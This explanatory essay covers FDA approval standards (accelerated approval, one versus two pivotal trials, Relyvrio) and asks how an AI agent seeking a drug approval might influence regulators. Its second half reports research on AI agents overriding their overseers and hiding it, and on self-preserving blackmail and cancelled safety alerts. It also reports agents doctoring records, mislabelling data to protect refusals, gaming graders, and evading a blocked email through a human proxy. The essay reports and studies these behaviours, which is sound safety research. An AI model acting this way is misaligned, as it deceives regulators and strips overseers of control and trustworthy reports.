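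The families wanted a drug that worked, but they still pressed the FDA to approve eteplirsen on very thin evidence. Some had watched a son do better than they expected. They also had no other treatment, and the drug seemed fairly safe, so the gamble may have been reasonable for each of them. Caring about the outcome gave them a reason to want good evidence but didn't make them good judges of it. An agent might also misjudge the evidence for a molecule it designed. If it thought the molecule had a 90 percent chance of working when the real chance was 10 percent, it would see the FDA's demand for another trial as needless delay and would lobby in good faith against a trial that was needed.

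### How often the proof arrives

Most accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs. Julia Beaver and colleagues at the FDA, including Pazdur, reviewed the first 25 years of these cancer approvals in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (2018) and counted 93 approved uses. By May 2017 the FDA considered the benefit confirmed for 55 percent of them, after a median of 3.4 years. It had withdrawn approval for 5 percent, and the benefit of the other 40 percent had not yet been confirmed.

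*Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined what the follow-up trials for the same 93 uses had measured. In 20 percent of cases, a trial found that patients lived longer. In another 20 percent, the follow-up trial showed improvement on the same surrogate endpoint that had supported the original approval, and in 21 percent, on a different surrogate. So the FDA often accepted a second surrogate result as confirmation of the first.

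The 93 included recent approvals that had had little time to produce results. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) addressed this by examining 46 uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 43 percent of them. The FDA had nonetheless converted 63 percent to regular approval. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 22 percent, and the rest were unresolved.

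These figures don't mean that more than half the drugs are useless. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a gain in survival. Delaying a tumour's growth may also be valuable in itself. But doctors often prescribe these drugs for years without knowing which ones help.

A drug can also improve a surrogate while harming patients. Kessler cited the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those heartbeats to save lives. The drugs did suppress them, but by Kessler's account they were associated with a 250 percent increase in deaths. An agent that wanted ALS patients to live longer, and that campaigned for approval based on a blood marker, would risk getting a drug approved that improved the marker but shortened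 patients' lives.

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, which is close to the first of TAG's conditions from 1994.

### Counting approvals and counting cures

Arithmetic explains some of the conflict between speed and proof. Suppose that 1,000 drug candidates reach their pivotal trials and 100 of them are effective. A trial passes an effective drug 90 percent of the time and, by luck, an ineffective one 2.5 percent of the time, which is the error rate that drug trials commonly allow. Suppose also that the FDA approves every drug that passes.

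If the FDA requires one trial, it approves 90 of the 100 effective drugs and about 22 of the 900 ineffective ones. If it requires two, the chance of passing both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, for an effective drug and 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000, for an ineffective one.

| Effective candidates out of 1,000 | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
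| 100 | One | 90 | About 22 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | About 1 |
| 500 | One | 450 | About 12 |
| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 |

An agent that counts approvals would rather require one trial than two, because it then gets about 112 approvals instead of 82. The choice is harder for an agent that counts cures, because dropping the second trial adds 9 drugs that work but also lets in about 22 that don't, leaving one approved drug in five ineffective.

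Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage an ineffective drug does. Let p be the share of candidates that are effective, and let c be the harm from approving an ineffective drug, measured against the good that an effective one does. If c is 0.5, two ineffective drugs cancel out the benefit of one effective drug. Moving from two trials to one raises the chance of approval by 0.09 for an effective drug (from 0.81 to 0.9) and by about 0.024 for an ineffective one. One trial is therefore better if

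0.09 p > 0.024 (1 − p) c.

With p at 0.1, one trial is better only if c is below about 0.4. The harm includes side effects, wasted money, and the damage TAG described, in which a useless drug keeps patients out of trials and becomes the standard researchers use to judge the next drug. For a rare disease with few patients available for trials, c could easily exceed 0.4.

If 500 of the candidates were effective, a second trial would block 45 good drugs to keep out about 12 bad ones. It would be worth requiring only if a bad drug did more than 3.7 times as much harm as a good drug did good. Better candidates therefore weaken the case for a second trial. This supports Amodei's argument that regulators should adapt if AI produces much better drugs, provided that the better drugs arrive before the rules change. An agent that lobbied for a one-trial standard because it expected its future candidates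 to be excellent would also be asking the FDA to accept today's candidates after a single trial.

The actual share of drugs that work varies between diseases. With the error rates used here, the 58 percent success rate across all phase 3 trials would mean that about 63 percent of the drugs tested work. At that level, one trial is usually enough. But nearly every drug that has reached a large ALS trial has failed, so an ALS agent should assume a share closer to the 100 in 1,000.

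A third option is for the FDA to require one trial with as many patients as the two trials together, and to set the error rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 2.5 percent. By the usual statistical approximation, this trial would detect about 91 percent of effective drugs. Out of 1,000 candidates with 100 effective, the FDA would approve about 91 good drugs and 1 bad one, which is better than under either of the other rules. Pooling the patients helps because a good drug no longer has to succeed twice in separate, smaller trials. TAG asked for something similar when it pressed Roche for fewer small studies and a much larger one.

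This arithmetic doesn't account for bias in a single big trial. If patients can guess from the side effects who is on the drug, adding thousands more patients doesn't remove that bias. The FDA notes in its June 2026 draft guidance that even two identical trials can share a flaw, and that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive.

### One pivotal trial in 2026

Makary and Prasad set out the one-trial policy in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2026, and accepted that an ineffective drug is more likely to pass one trial than two. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* reports their example of an inert substance, which has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argued that the two-trial rule came from a time when researchers understood much less about how drugs work. A company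 can now often show that its drug hits the right target and changes the disease in the expected way. In the terms of the worked example, this knowledge raises p before the pivotal trial begins.

They also thought that counting trials distracted people from judging their quality. They wrote that researchers could reach wrong conclusions "even with two, three, or four studies" if the comparison group was poor or the statistical plan was written after the results came in. A pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and they expected drug development to surge if companies had to pay for only one. They could still ask for more when a drug's mechanism is unclear or nonspecific, or when the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome or has some other deficiency.

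Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drug company Viatris, told European Pharmaceutical Review that the policy "creates space for outlier results to be mistaken for genuine breakthroughs" (*FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*). The 22 ineffective drugs in the example are outliers of this kind. Puranam suggested that one larger, more diverse and more rigorous trial could be an alternative to two trials, as could follow-up studies that the FDA actually enforces. Kaplan, who counted the studies behind recent approvals, also worries about the strength of the evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that some former FDA leaders objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

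Others doubted that much would change. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) suggested that the FDA's leaders were presenting a long-standing practice as new, and called the surge unlikely. One developer of cancer drugs said in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that she hadn't run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The policy matters more in fields where companies still normally run two trials.

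The draft guidance in June was more careful than the article. Under it, a company could rely on one trial if it added strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of related drugs or in related diseases. It could also run a trial that is "highly persuasive" on its own, with an outcome such as death or irreversible disability, consistent results across groups of patients and little missing data. Early-phase results may then be enough to support the trial. The FDA also warns that the usual 2.5 percent error rate may let through too many false positives when a drug was unlikely to work to begin with, for instance because scientists don't understand the disease well. If only 100 in 1,000 candidates are effective, each one is unlikely to work, and the FDA says it may demand a stricter threshold in such cases.

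However, the FDA may accept a looser threshold than usual for severe diseases without good treatments. It says many patients and carers have told it they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. ALS is poorly understood, which is a reason to ask for more proof, but it also kills people who have few other options, which is a reason to accept less. The draft leaves FDA reviewers to decide between these, so an agent arguing for its molecule could quote whichever passage supported its case.

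Lawyers disagree about what the draft changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second trial, where companies used to have to justify leaving it out. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) says the draft treats relying on one trial as routine but doesn't explicitly make it the default. By then Makary and Prasad had both left. In a letter that summer, the acting commissioner wrote that the agency's policies could be found in its guidance database, and that an earlier article by the two men had not stated FDA policy. The letter didn't mention their one-trial article, but companies could reasonably wonder whether that article stated FDA policy either.

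Arnold & Porter thinks the draft's preference for clinical outcomes over surrogate endpoints could signal a wider change in the FDA's attitude to accelerated approval. The agency may be asking for fewer trials but expecting more from each, which is roughly what TAG wanted in 1994.

### A drug for ALS approved on one trial

ALS patients have already seen an approval of this kind. In 2022 Amylyx Pharmaceuticals sought approval for its drug Relyvrio based on one trial of 137 patients, in which those on the drug had declined more slowly. Patients campaigned hard for it. The FDA's advisers voted 6 to 4 in March that the evidence wasn't enough, then met again in September and voted 7 to 2 in favour. At the second meeting, one of Amylyx's chief executives said the company would withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. The FDA approved Relyvrio that month.

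In March 2024 Amylyx announced that its drug had shown no benefit in the larger trial, which had 664 patients. Within a month the company began taking the drug off the market.

Patients had spent about 18 months taking, and in many cases paying for, a drug that didn't help them. But they did find out that it didn't work, whereas the families who campaigned for eteplirsen still didn't know after nine years whether it did. The main difference was that Amylyx had already enrolled a large trial by the time the FDA approved Relyvrio, so it didn't have to persuade patients to risk a placebo when they could get the drug from a pharmacy. An agent that wanted ALS cured could reasonably lobby for early approval if a large trial was already enrolled, and it should want the FDA to require the same of every other company's drug. An agent told only to win approval would have no use for the larger trial,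 because the results could only put that approval at risk.

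## What AI agents do when a rule or a judge stands between them and a goal

There seems to be no public report of an AI agent trying to influence a real drug regulator on its own initiative. This is only weak evidence that none has tried, because if an agent wrote an email and a hospital employee sent it, it would look like any other email from a sponsor. The available evidence comes from simulations, cases involving other gatekeepers, and research on how models behave towards whoever judges their work.

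In a simulation Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 contacted the FDA without being asked. The model was managing information for a fictional drug company. While working on a simple question from a simulated employee, it found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the FDA. Before the employee could step in, the model emailed its findings to the FDA and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and a news outlet.

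The model's instructions had told it to "act boldly in service of your values", though Anthropic saw similar, milder behaviour with subtler instructions. The model was trying to change the FDA's decision, but it opposed the drug and gave the regulator accurate information. Its email shows that an agent may write to officials without being asked. An agent convinced that a slow review was killing ALS patients might write to a senator for a similar reason. Anthropic warned that this kind of initiative could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, and an agent too confident in its own molecule would be in that position.

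An agent has also put pressure on a real gatekeeper, though not a regulator. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected some code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh first described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A day later, the agent was still active and nobody had admitted to owning it. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, he called the project a social experiment and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared.

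The agent attacked Shambaugh after he rejected its code, and if the operator is telling the truth, no one told it to. Shambaugh could veto the code, much as the FDA can veto a drug. But he was a single volunteer, and the agent had little to lose. An agent that publicly attacked an FDA reviewer would risk its sponsor's relationship with the agency.

### Blackmail and leaks in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional company and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The researchers then introduced an obstacle to that goal. The results below follow Salib's (2025) account in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*.

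| Situation | Harmful option | How often models took it |
|---|---|---|
| An executive plans to replace the agent | Blackmail him over an affair | 79% to 96% for five leading models |
| The company's plans conflict with the agent's goal | Leak secrets to a competitor | 4% to 100% across the 16 models |
| The same executive is trapped without enough air | Cancel the emergency alert | About 60% on average, from 0% to 94% |

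The leak test is the most relevant to drug approval. In the other two tests, the agent faced replacement, whereas an FDA rejection would stop the drug but leave the agent running. In the leak test, the researchers made clear that the agent would face no penalty for refusing to leak, so its goal was the only reason to do it. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, the models almost never misbehaved.

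Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Salib partly agrees. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Without those emails, he writes, many models would doubtless have tried persuasion before blackmail. This limits what the tests can show about regulators, because an agent would most likely try to persuade the FDA, and the emails made persuasion look useless.

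The models may also have realised that nobody was in danger. They misbehaved less in runs where they suspected a test, so the rates could be higher in real use if they believed the situation was real.

### What newer models do

Anthropic's later models do much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent. But a score of zero may depend partly on the model recognising the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

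Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that result in a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They looked for new failures in models from six companies and ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment. The project lead overrules it, says the decision is final and restricts where it can post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes overrode the lead openly, ranging from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. An ALS agent that behaved like these models might ignore its hospital's decision to accept an FDA refusal, but it would usually say so.

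Another scenario tested whether agents would obey a dishonest employer. The founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that revealed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.4 in 17 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The agents didn't need a goal of their own to do this. A trial sponsor that wanted to remove an unfavorable result from its files could get similar help from some models.

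In a simulation set inside Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. Leadership reviewed its concern and told it to drop the matter. After the claim was published, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It got around the block by giving the evidence to a nervous junior employee and drafting a question that she posted to researchers at other companies, though it told her several times that she didn't have to do anything.

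The hospital's agent would often need a person to act for it too. Many ALS patients would need far less persuading than an employee afraid of losing her job.

Lynch and colleagues designed their scenarios to find failures and adjusted them against particular models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They also shouldn't be used to rank models, since a model may look good only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

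### Pleasing a grader

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model may learn to do the task or to work out what the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.

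Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's conduct depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It became mostly honest when it believed the grader was honest. Believing the grader was ruthless barely changed its conduct, because it had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

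A regulator resembles a grader in some ways. Each gives a verdict that the agent needs and bases it mainly on what the agent submits. If the judge makes mistakes, an agent seeking a good verdict will prioritize appearing correct over actual correctness.

But a grader's verdicts repeatedly change the model during training, which the FDA's verdicts normally don't. Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about an invented European law that required a certain coding style. As training went on, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. When the grader wasn't involved, their choices between the law and either users or OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. Training had taught the models to follow the grader in particular, and there was no sign that it had taught them to please authorities in general.

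This research suggests what might happen if a developer rewarded an agent for winning FDA approvals, because the FDA would then be part of the grader. It doesn't show that a model will try to please the FDA. The FDA makes decisions too slowly and too rarely for much training, so the developer would probably use a second model that imitates FDA reviewers. The agent could then learn which flaws that model misses, as well as the FDA's standards.

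Models can also look for information about how they are judged. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI agents that misbehaved during a cybersecurity test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

### Applications that AI writes and AI reads

Drug approval gives an agent an unusual opportunity to learn what its judge accepts, because drug companies and the FDA both now use AI. Companies use it to draft regulatory documents, as Enveda did with Anthropic's Claude. FDA staff have had an AI tool called Elsa since June 2025, and its first version also ran on Claude. Elsa summarises side effects, compares drug labels and helps write code. At the launch, the FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans. The agency said more than 70 percent of staff had used it by December 2025.

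FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had invented studies and misrepresented real ones, though they also said it was useful for meeting notes and summaries. At the time, it couldn't access many of the documents that companies submit. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models can. Its use was voluntary, and people still made the decisions.

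An agent could study the FDA without access to Elsa. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs and, since July 2025, many of its letters declining to approve a drug. An agent could learn from these which trial designs, endpoints and explanations of missing data reviewers had objected to. It could then ask a commercial language model to read a draft as an FDA reviewer would, revise the draft and repeat the process hundreds of times. The FDA's real-time trials might eventually give the agent quicker feedback from the FDA itself.

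Much of this would be good for everyone. An agent that finds a missing table before the FDA does saves both sides time, and an agent that learns reviewers reject short ALS trials may design a longer trial. But through the same process, an agent can also find wording that satisfies a reader without fixing the underlying problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reader has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious side effect in any one description an agent writes. If the agent writes 20 descriptions, tests them all and keeps the one that draws the least criticism, the chance that at least one gets past the reader is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because it is only choosing the draft with the fewest objections.

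The calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes on different drafts are independent. Elsa would miss the side effect in the winning draft only if it had the same weaknesses as the model the agent practised on, which is more likely if both come from the same company. A human reviewer who opened the original data could still find the side effect, but a reviewer relying on Elsa's summary might have no reason to open the data. The FDA says Elsa doesn't learn from companies' submissions, so a sponsor couldn't train it by sending in applications.

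How an AI labels a transcript can also depend on what the label will be used for. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong answer 74 percent of the time. When it was told that the opposite label would be used that way, it was wrong only 3 percent of the time. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the errors. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, though the transcripts involved causes that Claude models seem particularly inclined to defend.

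Nobody appears to have tested whether Elsa has this weakness with drug applications. If it does, an application that emphasized how many ALS patients would die without the drug might get a more favorable summary of the same data. Such appeals can sway human reviewers too, but the FDA can at least ask several of them.

### How well AI persuades people

An agent could also try to persuade people directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate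 experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply, while the AI averaged 294. Researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that limiting how much a sponsor can send would be a simple way to protect regulators. It would also help a reviewer facing forty messages from one agent.

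Drug reviewers are harder to persuade than the people in these experiments because they work in teams, know the subject and can take months to check a claim. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points with people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points with those who knew less. An agent might therefore do better with patients, journalists and members of Congress, who could then pressure the FDA.

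People already use AI for public campaigns. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proposals on energy and the environment had attracted large numbers of comments, often written with AI. A U.S. House bill, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), is meant to help federal agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments. A California bill would let public agencies in the state ignore AI-generated feedback, Planning Magazine reports. Rules like these are easier to apply to an agent that files comments itself than to one whose 400 comments are each signed by a different real patient.

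### Simulated markets and regulators

Some researchers have put AI agents into games with a regulator or a set of market rules. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play users, developers and regulators. Developers could obey or break the rules, and regulators could choose whether to enforce them.

In their main set-up, a developer whose product users trust earns 4, minus 0.5 if it obeys. If it disobeys and the regulator enforces the rules, it loses 1.5. When the chance of enforcement is e, a purely self-interested developer should therefore obey if

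4 − 0.5 > 4 − 1.5e,

which means if e is above one third. The models didn't follow the payoffs this neatly. In some versions GPT-4o's developers both obeyed and disobeyed, and the two models reacted differently when users could see the regulator's reputation. Neither could lobby, because the game had no such move and the players couldn't talk to each other. It shows how two older models respond to enforcement, but can't show whether they would try to prevent it.

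Enforcement also mattered in *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied agents that ran competing firms and could collude by dividing a market. Monitoring the agents and enforcing the rules reduced collusion more than banning it in their instructions. A hospital that only tells its agent not to mislead the FDA may therefore get less protection than one that checks what the agent sends.

Agents can also know a rule and break it. *ReguSim* (2026) tests for this in a simulated financial market, where a trading agent might correctly cite a ban on selling certain shares and then sell them. Some trading agents rarely broke the order rules partly because they traded little. An agent working on a cure for ALS would likewise look well behaved if it had not yet filed anything with the FDA.

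Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, found that a trader can influence a regulator without communicating with it, by releasing a new AI model. In their example, two traders, Alice and Bob, choose AI models to bargain for them, and a regulator picks the fairest market rules. At first Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. She would use it under the existing rules and make the market less fair, so the regulator switches to different rules. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

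Shapira and colleagues calculated this from records of games played by AI models, in which no agent planned the manoeuvre. But something similar could happen in medicine. If a company could produce thousands of drug applications with AI, the FDA might change its rules before receiving any of them, to avoid being overwhelmed.

Most of these experiments are very simple. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that studies of AI agents in markets often have only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. A real attempt to influence the FDA would involve companies, patients, Congress and the courts over several years.

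### Training that improves conduct

Better results on the blackmail test came largely from changes in training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

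A much smaller set of examples worked about as well, although none of them resembled the tests. In each example, a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks an AI for advice, and the AI helps them think it through. Training on these examples improved the model's behavior when it faced such a choice itself. This is encouraging for drug regulation because no developer can write an example for every way of misleading the FDA. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

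The protection may depend on small details. On a test set in cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage work when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. A hospital that gave its agent another name might have made that older model a little less safe. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, so an agent trained to win approvals could still learn to mislead reviewers.

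Good conduct in these tests doesn't rule out lobbying either. The researchers produced the examples that brought the rate down to about 3 percent by temporarily instructing Claude to be honest, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. They also told it to respond to an unjust rule by "advocating loudly for the changing of that rule". An agent that learned all of this would not bribe or deceive the FDA. But if it decided that the FDA's rules were unjust to ALS patients, it might campaign against them harder than an agent without the training.
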